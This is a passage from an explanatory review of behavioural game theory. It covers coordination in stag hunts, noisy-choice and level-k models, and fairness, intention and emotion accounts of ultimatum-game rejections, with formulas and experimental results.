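Parravano and Poulsen suspect that equal prizes lead people to ask "what should we do?", while unequal prizes lead them to ask "what should I do?" They leave open whether players with unequal prizes stop noticing the label, or still notice it but doubt that the other player will act on it.

### How often coordination succeeds

Stag hunts show most directly how often people choose the better equilibrium. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight experiments with 970 players who changed partners between rounds and could not talk. Some of those experiments used a game with the same proportions as the stag hunt described earlier, where stag is worth choosing only if you are at least 75 percent sure the other hunter will choose it too. In that game, 60 percent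 chose stag in the first round and 56 percent in the eighth. The average changed little, but in the eighth round everyone chose stag in some sessions and nobody did in others. When the payoffs required 80 percent confidence instead, the share choosing stag fell from 41 percent to 13 percent.

The same researchers then had students play 16 stag hunts at once, with payoffs that varied widely. In the last round, 97 percent chose stag in a game where it was worth choosing if they were at least 24 percent sure their partner would too. Only 9 percent did in a game where they had to be 91 percent sure. The confidence required is a good but rough guide to what people do. In one game, stag was the better bet if the partner was equally likely to choose either option, yet the share choosing it rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another. People chose stag more often when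 they played a single game instead of 16 together, even in a game where hare was the better bet.

Hare hunters might dislike risk, in which case their choice would look like a departure only because we counted money and ignored their attitude to risk. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this by paying some players in chances of winning a fixed $35, which should make them care only about their average number of points. These players behaved almost the same as the others, so doubt about the other player seems to matter much more than dislike of risk. *Coordination and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2025) found that players who choose stag are more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games, which suggests that some people tolerate this doubt better than others.

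Coordination also depends on how people respond to a failed attempt. Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014) describes an experiment in India by Brooks, Hoff and Pandey in which men played a stag hunt repeatedly. High-caste men were less likely than low-caste men to settle on stag. They were also 29 percentage points less likely to try stag again after hunting it alone and getting the worst payoff.

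Colin Camerer's 2003 textbook on experimental games listed "coordination failure is common" among its basic conclusions, but Devetag and Ortmann think failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They list many changes that raise effort besides small groups, low effort costs and lasting partners. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin gave players 101 effort levels, so trying a slightly higher one risked little money, and choices tended to rise gradually. Weber started with small groups and added members slowly, letting newcomers see the group's record, and some groups kept their high effort as they grew. Cachon and Camerer charged players a fee to take part. Choices rose because players could expect that nobody who had paid the fee would choose a number certain to lose money.

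Communication can also help players coordinate, but not always. In a stag hunt by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, hare paid 800 whatever the partner did, and stag paid 1,000 if both players chose it. Players who couldn't communicate mostly failed to coordinate on stag, and letting both send a message first solved the problem. Robert Aumann doubted that messages would always work. If hare pays 900 when the partner hunts stag and 700 when the partner hunts hare, a player who plans to hunt hare still wants the partner to hunt stag. Players will therefore announce "stag" whatever they plan to do, so the announcement carries no information. Two later experiments found evidence that he was right.

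Bornstein and colleagues got high effort by making groups compete. When only the group with the higher minimum earned anything, average effort in the tenth round was 5.3, compared with about 2.5 in groups that played alone. Part of the increase came from removing the safe option of choosing 1 for a guaranteed 70 pesetas. When they kept that guarantee and added a bonus for the winners, average effort ended at 4.0. Telling groups how the others were doing had no effect when no money depended on it.

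Most of these results show that an experimenter can get groups to succeed, not that groups usually do. Devetag and Ortmann argue that talk, repetition and the chance to watch others are ordinary features of life, but concede that a review of experiments cannot settle how common failure is. Failure remains common where effort is costly and groups have no help beyond a leader. In *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (2015), Dong, Montero and Possajennikov chose payoffs that made high effort a poor bet and gave each group a leader, who either suggested a number or chose one first in full view. Only 30 to 40 percent of new groups kept their minimum above the lowest level. Groups already at the lowest level did not escape it for long under either kind of leader. A sizeable minority of followers chose the lowest effort whatever the leader did, and one such person in a group is enough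 to make the lowest effort everyone else's best reply.

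## How much do mistakes and limited reasoning explain?

Players in a Nash equilibrium choose a best reply to what they expect from the others, and their expectations are correct. Players in the laboratory may misjudge which option pays more, or they may reason well from a wrong guess about the others. Economists have a family of models for each mistake, and the basic versions of both assume that players care only about money. If these models could reproduce what people do, there would be little need to bring in fairness or anger.

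### Noisy choices

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, borrowed statistical models in which people choose better options more often, but not always. In the usual version, called logit, the probability that a player chooses option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(λ × *u*(*a*)) / [sum of exp(λ × *u*(*b*)) over every available option *b*]

Here *u*(*a*) is the average payoff the player expects from option *a*, and λ, the precision, measures how strongly payoffs affect the choice. At λ = 0 the player picks at random. As λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, only the gap between their expected payoffs matters, so players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff.

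In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, but not always, and expect others to do the same. Their expectations are correct, including about how often others make mistakes. Because players' choices respond to changes in payoffs, the model can explain Goeree and Holt's finding that effort falls when it becomes more expensive, even though the set of Nash equilibria stays the same.

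### A few steps of reasoning

The classic evidence for limited reasoning comes from the beauty-contest game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins a prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces other readers will find prettiest.

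The average cannot be more than 100, so two thirds of it cannot be more than 67, and nobody has a reason to choose a higher number. If everyone sees this, nobody has a reason to choose a number above 44 either, and so on down to 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds for a prize of 20 marks (about $13) per round. The average guess in the first round of the two-thirds game was 36.7. Nobody chose 0 in that game or in sessions where the fraction was one half, and only 6 percent chose a number below 10.

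The guesses were far from random, though. In the two-thirds game, someone who thinks the others will pick at random expects an average of 50 and should choose 33. Someone who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22, and the next step is 15. In the one-half and two-thirds sessions, almost half the guesses were close to the first or second step, with few in between. Only 6 to 10 percent were three or more steps down.

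In the level-k model of this pattern, each player best-responds to an opponent they believe reasons one step less. Level-0 players are usually assumed to choose at random, level-1 players best-respond to level 0, level-2 players to level 1, and so on.

Most of Nagel's players were wrong about the equilibrium, but playing it would not have helped them. The best guess in the two-thirds sessions was about 25, so anyone who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 would have lost to someone who stopped after two steps. A two-player version separates bad reasoning from doubts about the opponent, because the lower number always wins and 0 can never lose. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, report that in this version 24 community college students chose 54 on average and 24 Caltech students chose 22. These guesses were mistakes, since no belief about the other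 player makes them better choices than 0.

Camerer and colleagues also changed what players believe about each other. A level-2 player thinks that everyone else is at level 1. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a player who reasons two steps thinks the others are a mixture of people who reason less, and knows the right proportions. The share of players who do *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution,

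*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) × τ^*k* / *k*!

where τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, 22 percent of players do no steps, 33 percent do one, 25 percent do two and 13 percent do three. In the guessing game, a two-step player then takes 40 percent of the others to be guessing at random and 60 percent to be choosing 33. That makes the expected average 40, and the best guess 27 instead of 22.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ in 24 sets of beauty-contest data. Typical values were between 1.3 and 1.6, but the estimates varied widely. The average guess was 38 among 20 chief executives, 24 among 26 portfolio managers and 19 among 136 game theorists. Training, and probably practice, changes how far people reason or how far they think others will.

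Guesses fall quickly when the game is repeated. In one of Nagel's two-thirds sessions the average fell from 40 to 29, 20 and 17. The most common guess in every round stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average, so the players did not seem to be reasoning more deeply. The group approached the equilibrium because that average kept falling.

A guess of 33 is only indirect evidence of how the player reasoned. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, therefore asked 394 students for both a strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and their beliefs about other people's strategies. A student who always defects may think that others choose strategies at random, which is a level-1 belief, or that others will always defect, which is a level-2 belief, and we can't tell which from the strategy alone. A substantial share of students gave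 strategies and beliefs that together fitted level 1 or level 2. Those who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to be at level 2, and level 2 was more common in the last of 25 repeated games than in the first. So experience may deepen reasoning in some games, though Nagel saw no sign of this over four rounds of guessing.

### Both models in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt described earlier, stag pays 4 if the partner also chooses it and 0 otherwise, and hare always pays 3. A level-1 player expects the partner to choose at random, so stag would earn 2 on average and the player chooses hare. A level-2 player expects the partner to choose hare and does the same, as does every higher level. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, only the 22 percent of people who do not reason at all choose stag, and they do so half the time, so stag makes up 11 percent of choices overall.

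For the logit model, let *p* be the probability that each player chooses stag. Stag then earns 4*p* and hare earns 3, so in equilibrium

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(λ × (3 − 4*p*)))

When λ = 1, the solution is that about 6 percent of players choose stag. Stag then earns 0.24 on average, which is 2.76 less than hare, and a player with λ = 1 chooses an option that earns 2.76 less about 6 percent of the time. At higher values of λ, the equation can have several solutions. At λ = 4, the share of players choosing stag can be almost zero, 87 percent, or 97 percent. Researchers usually pick the solution they reach by starting from random play and gradually raising λ. In games of this kind, that path ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which here is both players choosing hare.

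Both models therefore predict that very few people will hunt stag. In the experiments that Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim pooled, 60 percent chose stag in the first round of a game with these proportions. No value of λ can produce that figure, because hare still pays more on average when 60 percent of players choose stag, and logit players choose the option that pays more at least half the time. The model allows only stag shares of up to 50 percent or above 75 percent. A mixture of groups that settled on different equilibria could average 60 percent in later rounds, but not in the first, before anyone has seen a result.

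Changing the assumption about how level-0 players behave can correct level-k's prediction. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that all of a level-k model's predictions depend on this assumption. If level-0 players choose stag four times in five because 4 is the largest payoff, stag earns an average of 3.2 against them, and players at every higher level choose stag. The model then predicts the opposite outcome, but the rules of the game don't determine which assumption about level 0 is right.

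The models do better at predicting how behaviour changes from one game to another. Camerer and colleagues consider a stag hunt in which stag pays 1 if the whole group chooses it. A one-step player assumes that the others choose at random. In a pair, the partner would then choose stag half the time, so the one-step player chooses stag if hare pays less than 0.5. In a group of three, both partners would choose stag a quarter of the time, so hare has to pay less than 0.25. If hare pays 0.4, then with τ = 1.5 the model predicts that 89 percent choose stag in pairs and 11 percent in groups of three. The predicted drop is too abrupt, but larger groups do move towards the safe choice, as they did in the minimum-effort game.

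### Fit across many games

A single game is a poor test of a model, because a model with an adjustable parameter can usually get close to one set of results. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten datasets with a total of 142 games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested it on the rest. In 82 percent of the games, at least one person chose an option that no Nash equilibrium uses, so the researchers had to add random errors to the Nash prediction before they could score it. Even then, it did worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the datasets.

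Models of noisy choice and models of limited reasoning each did better than the other on about the same number of datasets. A model that combined the two, first proposed by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson in 1994, did best overall, which suggests that people both make mistakes and stop reasoning early. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) reached a similar conclusion from experiments designed to distinguish the two explanations.

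The fitted numbers are harder to take literally. Camerer and colleagues recommended 1.5 as the average number of reasoning steps, but Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated between 0.51 and 0.59 for the same model. Under the Poisson formula, the lower estimate would mean that 55 to 60 percent of people choose completely at random. It seems more likely that it reflects ordinary mistakes by people who do reason, because the model allows only level-0 players to make mistakes.

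Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player games with two options each, and gave no feedback between games. They scored each model on a scale where 0 percent means guessing at random and 100 percent means matching a neural network trained on the same data. Nash equilibrium scored 24 percent. A simple model with one step of reasoning, logit noise and some risk aversion scored 82 percent.

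Zhu and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by letting the amount of noise differ from game to game, which raised the score to 96 percent. They think some games are harder than others. People took longer over the games with more noise in the model and were less sure of their answers, although both correlations were modest (0.21 to 0.24). Inequality between the players' payoffs was one of the features that marked a game as hard, but some of the noise in those games could also come from people disliking unequal results.

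Recent work on unfamiliar board games supports the idea that people think only a little way ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented 121 variations on games like noughts and crosses and asked 238 people, before they had played, who would probably win. Their model simulates about six quick games between players who look one move ahead and choose among the moves with the same kind of logit rule. It explained 81 percent of the variation in people's answers, about as much as the noise in those answers allows. A model whose players looked about five moves ahead explained 65 percent, and one whose players moved at random explained 47 percent. Looking one move ahead differs slightly from reasoning one step about another person's beliefs, but both are ways to handle an unfamiliar game with little mental effort.

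Some influences on play lie outside all of these models. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 6 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and the other player 3. Suppose each player's payoff then rises by 4.5 whenever the other defects and falls by 4.5 whenever the other cooperates. Defecting still earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the other does, so Nash equilibrium, logit and level-k all predict the same play as before. But mutual defection now pays 8.5 each and mutual cooperation 1.5, so there is no longer a dilemma. *Do Nonstrategic Considerations Matter for Behavior in Games?* (García-Galocha, Iñarra and Iriberri, 2022) uses this pair as an illustration and reports experiments on larger games built in the same way. People played differently in games for which these theories predict the same play, and their choices tended to shift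 towards the outcome with the largest total payoff.

### The responder has nobody to predict

An ultimatum responder faces a simple decision. Accepting an offer of 2 out of 10 earns 2, and rejecting it earns nothing. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends the noisy-choice model to games played in turns, like this one. Under the logit rule, the responder rejects an offer of 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(2λ)). For other offers, the amount offered replaces the 2.

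| Offer out of 10 | Rejected if λ = 0.5 | Rejected if λ = 1 | Rejected if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 3 | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

The model correctly predicts the direction in which rejections change. Responders reject less often when rejecting costs them more money, so they accept larger offers more often. They rejected almost no offers in the Indian villages where a year's income was at stake.

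Noise among responders should also make proposers more generous, because a tiny offer is more likely to be turned down by accident. With λ = 1 for both players, the predicted average offer is about 2.4 out of 10. With λ = 0.3 it rises to 3.7, close to what people offer in experiments, but then a quarter of proposers would offer more than half and responders would refuse nearly one in five equal splits. In experiments, proposers seldom offer more than half, and responders almost always accept an equal split.

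Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025), in *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*, fit students' ultimatum offers well with a related model. They took each player's level of randomness from offers in the dictator game. But a dictator's offer can't be rejected, so counting gifts as randomness assumes that no gift was deliberate.

The logit model underpredicts how often responders reject low offers. Accepting a positive offer always pays more than rejecting it, so the model's predicted probability of rejection never exceeds one half. Yet most responders in industrial societies reject offers of 2 out of 10, and most responders in Pittsburgh who were offered 3 out of 10 rejected it.

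Higher stakes cause a similar problem. If a responder refuses $2 out of $10 in 30 percent of cases, the same precision implies that they would refuse $20 out of $100 in about 0.02 percent of cases. Yet in the $100 experiment by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, some responders refused as much as $30. People do reject less often as the stakes rise, but the rate falls much more slowly than a fixed precision implies.

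Limited reasoning explains even less, and level-k models account for neither the rejections nor the 40 percent offers. The responder moves last and doesn't have to predict anyone's choice, so a responder at any level above 0 accepts any positive offer. A proposer at level 2 or above therefore expects the responder to accept a tiny offer. A level-1 proposer thinks the responder accepts or rejects at random whatever the offer, and so has no reason to offer anything.

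People in different societies also respond differently to the same offer. Responders in the big Hadza camp refused most low offers, while the Machiguenga refused hardly any, though both groups were tiny. Comparing 2 with 0 is equally easy in both societies. Giving each society its own precision parameter could account for the Machiguenga but not the Hadza camp, where refusals were well above the half that random choice would produce.

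Random noise in how players value their options could describe rejections in the ultimatum game without assuming any taste for rejecting. Suppose a responder's feeling about rejecting varies at random, worth 3 extra units with probability 0.7 and minus 7 with probability 0.3, which averages to zero. The responder then rejects an offer of 2 in 70 percent of cases. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if researchers may choose the noise freely, a quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of choices in any single game, even when the noise averages zero and is independent across options. A good fit in one game is therefore not evidence for the model unless the noise is restricted.

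The logit form is one such restriction, because it requires people to choose the better-paying option more often, and refusals of low offers break that rule. Haile and colleagues suggest another, holding the noise fixed while the game's payoffs change. A responder's own payoffs from accepting and rejecting an offer are the same whether a person or a random device made it, and whether or not the proposer had a fairer option. With fixed noise, responders should refuse that offer equally often in all these cases.

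## How much do concerns for fairness and intentions explain?

A responder who refuses 2 units out of 10 gives up 2 and also takes 8 away from the proposer. Models that count only the responder's own money leave out the proposer's loss. Economists say that people have social preferences when they care about other people's payoffs or intentions as well as their own payoff. Some formulas for these preferences depend only on how much money each player ends up with, while others also include the reasons for the other player's actions.

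### Disliking unequal outcomes

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed the best-known formula. In a two-player game, a player's utility is

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *x* is the player's own money and *y* is the other player's. The number α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. A person with both at zero cares only about their own money, and anyone else has some inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. They also keep β below 1, because a person with a β of 1 would be willing to throw money away to reduce their lead.

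A responder who accepts 2 out of 10 ends up 6 units behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α, where α is the loss the responder feels from each unit of being behind. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder rejects if α is more than 1/3. Someone whose α is exactly 1/3 is just willing to give up 1 unit to take 4 from a person who is ahead, which is the same rate as giving up 2 to take 8 by rejecting this offer.

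| Offer out of 10 | Value of accepting | Rejected if α is above | Predicted rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 8α | 0.125 | 70% |
| 2 | 2 − 6α | 0.33 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 − 4α | 0.75 | 40% |
| 4 | 4 − 2α | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | never | 0% |

The last column uses a population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, in which 30 percent of people have an α of 0, 30 percent 0.5, 30 percent 1 and 10 percent 4. With the formula, unlike the logit model, most people can refuse an offer of 2 while everyone accepts an equal split. The formula also accounts for what proposers do. With these responders, a proposer who cares only about money does best by offering a third of the sum, which 90 percent accept, and earns 6 units on average. Everyone would accept 4.44, but the proposer would then earn only 5.56. Proposers who mind being ahead offer more, and those with a β above 0.5 offer half, because they would rather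 give a unit away than keep it.

Fehr and Schmidt chose these numbers to match ultimatum experiments, so a better test is whether the same numbers work in other games. In the four cities where Roth and colleagues ran their ultimatum games, they also had nine proposers compete for one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. Within five or six rounds the responder was getting almost everything. The formula predicts this whatever the values of α and β. A proposer who offers an even split loses to someone who offers more, so he earns nothing and still ends up behind the responder. So the same people can split money evenly in one game and accept a very lopsided result in another.

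The assumed population also fits behavior fairly well in games where each group member decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. In the last round of such games, 73 percent of players paid in nothing. When players could pay to punish those who held back money, about 80 percent paid in everything. Under the assumed population, groups of four would almost never cooperate without punishment, but 61 percent of them could sustain full contributions with it.

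The formula does worse in the dictator game. It predicts that a dictator with a β above 0.5 will give half and everyone else will give nothing, but in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues about 60 percent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest curving the formula, so that each additional unit of advantage over the other player bothers a person more than the last. The formula also predicts poorly when stakes are large. Multiplying every sum by 1,000 multiplies every utility by 1,000, so a responder who refuses a fifth of $10 should also refuse a fifth of a year's income. In the Indian villages, hardly anyone refused an offer when that much was at stake.

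Inequity aversion doesn't determine which equilibrium people will reach in a stag hunt. Two hunters who make the same choice earn the same, so stag and hare both remain equilibria. But inequity aversion does change how confident a player must be that the partner will hunt stag before doing the same. With the payoffs used earlier, a player with an α of 1/3 and a β of 0 needs to be 80 percent sure instead of 75, because being left with nothing while the partner has a hare hurts more. A player with both numbers at 0.5 needs to be only 64 percent sure, because having a hare while the partner has nothing is also unpleasant.

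### Shares and kindness

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels (2000) built a similar model in which players care about their own money and their own share of the total. For a given amount of money, a player is happiest with an equal share, and if everyone gets nothing the shares count as equal. An offer of 2 out of 10 gives the responder 2 units and a 20 percent share, while rejecting gives 0 units and an equal share, so some responders will reject. If rejecting instead cuts both payoffs to a tenth, the shares stay the same, and the model predicts that a responder will accept any offer. With more than two players, the model implies that people ignore inequality among the others. Fehr and Schmidt (2005), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, cite an experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin that contradicts this. One player chose between 575 for each of three people and a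 split of 600 for the chooser and 900 and 300 for the others. The chooser's share is a third in both cases, so the model predicts that the chooser will take the 600, but 54 percent chose equal payoffs.

Matthew Rabin (1993) had already made intentions part of the payoffs. In his model, a player's kindness is the amount they give the other player minus the midpoint between the most and the least they could have given, divided by the difference between the most and the least. Suppose a responder would accept any offer, and the proposer must choose between an 8/2 split, which gives the responder 2, and an equal split, which gives the responder 5. The midpoint is 3.5, so the kindness of 8/2 is (2 − 3.5)/3 = −0.5. If the only alternative is for the proposer to keep all 10, the midpoint is 1 and the same offer has a kindness of +0.5. With no alternative, its kindness is 0. A player's utility is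 their own money plus the product of the other player's kindness and (1 + their own kindness), so being unkind to an unkind person raises utility.

Rabin's model is hard to use for prediction. Kindness depends on what each player believes the other believes, so a game can have one equilibrium in which both players are nice because they expect niceness and another in which both are hostile. In the ultimatum game, some of the model's equilibria have proposers offering more than half, which real proposers hardly ever do. The predictions also depend on the unit in which payoffs are measured. Since kindness always lies between −1 and 0.5, hurting an unkind player can add at most 1.5 to utility. A responder would therefore never refuse $2 if payoffs are measured in dollars, but might if they are measured in tens of dollars.

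### Who made the offer, and what else could they have offered?

In the models of Fehr and Schmidt and of Bolton and Ockenfels, a responder's answer to an 8/2 offer depends only on those two amounts. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this with small ultimatum games that varied the proposer's alternative to 8/2. Refusal rates for 8/2 varied systematically with the alternative, and were higher when the proposer could have chosen an equal split than when 8/2 was the only possible offer, as Rabin's kindness scores would suggest. Falk and colleagues conclude that models based only on who gets how much money cannot fully capture how people punish.

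Sally Blount (1995) compared offers chosen by the proposer with offers chosen by a random device, where the responder knew that the proposer was not responsible. Fehr and Schmidt report that some responders rejected positive but unequal offers in both conditions, and that responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen. Rejections of chance offers cannot be punishment for bad intentions. Some may be mistakes of the kind that quantal response models describe, but the rest suggest that people also dislike the unequal outcome itself.

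Fehr and Schmidt answer that α can reflect a wish to punish bad intentions rather than a dislike of inequality as such. People judge intentions largely by how unequal the results are, so a responder who wants to punish bad intentions will behave much like one who dislikes being behind. α can therefore be lower when a random device makes the offer, but it should stay the same in every game where people choose deliberately. For example, a responder who demands 3 out of 10 from a person has an α of 0.75, while the same responder demanding 2 from a random device has an α of 0.33. This explains the results of Blount's experiment, but not why people treat a deliberate 8/2 offer differently when the proposer's alternatives change.

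Studies disagree about whether intentions matter. Two 1997 studies by Bolton and Jordi Brandts, one with Elena Katok and one with Ockenfels, found no sign that they do. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher later combined concerns about unequal outcomes and intentions in one theory. In it, an unequal outcome matters more if the other player could have avoided it, but still matters somewhat if they could not. Fehr and Schmidt grant that this theory fits the data better, but say it is significantly more complex.

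If a computer makes the offer and nobody collects the proposer's share, inequity aversion gives a responder no reason to refuse even 1 out of 10, because no other person is ahead. Concern for intentions gives no reason either, because there is no one to punish. If a real person collects the proposer's share, the computer is just another random device, and inequity aversion predicts the same refusals as for a human proposer.

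### What responders expect

A responder might compare an offer with what they expected instead of with an equal split. In a 2009 experiment by the psychologist Alan Sanfey, people who had been told to expect fair offers rejected significantly more offers than people who had been told to expect unfair ones. Both groups saw identical offers, so inequity aversion cannot explain the difference. In a 2013 study, Sanfey and Luke Chang measured the expectations people already had, and found that the gap between the offer and the expected offer explained decisions substantially better than inequity aversion alone.

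Vavra, Chang and Sanfey (2018) changed expectations more precisely in *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*. They had 62 people, mostly young women, respond to 180 offers from a pot of €20. Before every five rounds, participants saw a chart of what the next group of proposers had supposedly offered in an earlier experiment. The charts varied in the average and spread of the offers. Half of the participants clearly changed their answers with the chart. Another 39 percent behaved in a way the researchers could not distinguish from inequity aversion, and 11 percent followed self-interest. The average in the chart changed the smallest offer people would accept, and the spread changed how strictly they kept to that limit.

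Each offer appeared on the same screen as the chart, with an arrow marking its place, so the chart was hard to ignore. Some participants may have followed it because they thought they were supposed to. Expectations could also affect how people judge intentions, because a low offer from a group known for generosity looks more like a deliberate slight than the same offer from a stingy group. If people judge offers by what is usual, that would help explain why the Machiguenga, who offered little, almost never refused low offers. It would not explain how different amounts became usual among the Machiguenga and in Pittsburgh. The formal model of anger in the next section also starts from expectations.

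### Morality or spite?

Responders may also turn down low offers on principle. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, combined this motive with inequity aversion in one formula. They model a moral person as someone who asks what would happen if the other player acted as they do. To make this question meaningful, they assume that each player plans for both roles, choosing an offer to make and the lowest offer to accept. Leaving out any dislike of being ahead, utility is

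(1 − κ) × (own payoff) − α × (how far behind the player is) + κ × (payoff from playing a copy of oneself)

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on morality.

In this model, people reject positive offers only if α is above zero. Morality alone gives no reason to reject, because a person who refused the offer they would make themselves would get nothing when playing against a copy of themselves. But morality raises the lowest offer that people with a positive α will accept. If players value money in proportion to its amount, the lowest acceptable offer out of 10 is 10α/(1 − κ + 2α), as long as the player's own offer is at least that high. With an α of 1/3, it is 2 when κ is 0 and about 2.9 when κ is 0.5. It rises because a higher κ reduces the weight on the player's own money but not on the dislike of being behind.

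Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that spite drives rejections, but what they call spite is Fehr and Schmidt's α. In their set-up, this parameter does not distinguish wanting the other player to have less from disliking being behind, so the result does not show that rejecters are malicious. It also concerns only one kind of morality. Someone who believes that people ought to punish unfairness has a moral reason to reject that the formula leaves out.

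They then fitted the model to the choices of 96 people in an earlier experiment at Tilburg by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger. The best description had three types of people. The fitted model predicts that the first type, 38 percent of the sample, would give nothing as dictators and reject some low offers. The second, 29 percent, would give nearly 40 percent as dictators and also reject some low offers. The remaining 33 percent would give about a tenth and accept any offer. Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2014. In their data, people who gave nothing and people who gave half were the most likely to demand a lot as responders.

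If people reject low offers out of a general commitment to fairness, they should also be more cooperative in other games. The theory of strong reciprocity implies something like this, because it treats rewarding kindness and punishing unkindness as parts of one preference. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, found that people who rejected such offers were not especially cooperative in other games. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, recruited people who had shown extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory and found that they rejected unfair offers no more often than a comparison group. One questionnaire measure of altruism did predict rejection, but the altruists did not score higher on it than the comparison group.

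These results are evidence against the idea that responders reject offers for the public good, but not against inequity aversion, since a person can dislike having less than others without disliking having more. But a responder who only wants to narrow the gap should accept every offer in an impunity game, where rejection does not reduce the proposer's payoff. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) compares both inequity aversion and the wish to punish with a rival account, in which anger overrides people's preferences.

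### One set of numbers for every game?

Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked objected in 2010 that Fehr and Schmidt's theory includes the selfish model as a special case, where α and β are both 0. If researchers choose α and β after seeing the data, the theory can never fit worse than the selfish model. Binmore and Shaked also complained that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the distribution of α and β in the population without formally estimating it, and had assumed without support from the data that people with a higher α always have a higher β.

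This last assumption matters for groups that can punish. One way for a group of four to sustain full contributions is to include at least one person who strongly minds both being behind and being ahead. In the assumed population, 10 percent of people have the highest α and 40 percent have a β above 0.5. If everyone with the highest α also has a β above 0.5, 34 percent of groups include someone with both. If the two traits are unrelated, only 15 percent do.

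Fehr and Schmidt called their own comparison "rather crude" and proposed a stricter test, estimating how much each person dislikes inequality from one game and using that to predict the person's choices in another. Their best defence against the charge that their model is too flexible is that they set the distribution of these preferences using ultimatum games and did not adjust it for the other games, so those games could have contradicted it. In their 2005 survey, they add that economists had good reason to avoid explaining behaviour by preferences when nobody could measure them, but that experiments can now do this.

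Later estimates have been mixed. Some researchers found people who mind being ahead more than being behind, contrary to the theory's assumption, and others found much smaller values of α than Fehr and Schmidt assumed. In their 2025 study, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe use estimates fitted to van Leeuwen and Alger's data to predict that the average responder would accept anything above 3 percent of the sum, whereas responders in the study by Brañas-Garza and colleagues demanded 33 percent.

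Part of the gap comes from the games used to produce the estimates. Van Leeuwen and Alger's participants chose for both roles before knowing which they would have, which tends to make people more generous, and they could only accept or reject a split. In the most unequal game, accepting gave the responder 15 and the proposer 85, and rejecting gave each of them 10. Rejecting lowers the responder's payoff by 5 and the proposer's by 75, so it is worthwhile for anyone with an α above 0.07. In Fehr and Schmidt's population, 70 percent would therefore reject that split, but 81 percent of van Leeuwen and Alger's participants accepted it.

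## What does the emotional-response explanation say?

People who explain rejections by emotion think a stingy offer makes the responder angry, and the anger affects whether the responder accepts. Timing therefore matters, whereas in Fehr and Schmidt's formula the responder's dislike of being behind is the same before an offer arrives, when it arrives and an hour later. Researchers have developed the emotional explanation in three different ways. Anger may override the responder's interest in the money. It may instead become part of what the responder wants, in a way regular enough to express as a formula. Or a hot temper may benefit the responder, because proposers who know about it offer more.

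### Wounded pride

Pillutla and Murnighan (1996), in *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite*, proposed the wounded pride/spite model. In this model, a responder who knows how much there is to divide judges a small offer unfair, takes it as an affront to their self-image, gets angry, and rejects it out of spite. This doesn't happen if the responder doesn't know the total, and so can't judge the offer, or can't hold the proposer responsible for it. In their experiment, responders rejected offers most often when they knew the total and could hold the proposer responsible, and anger explained rejections better than judgements of unfairness did. Two people can therefore agree that an offer of 2 out of 10 is unfair, but only the one who gets angry will reject it.

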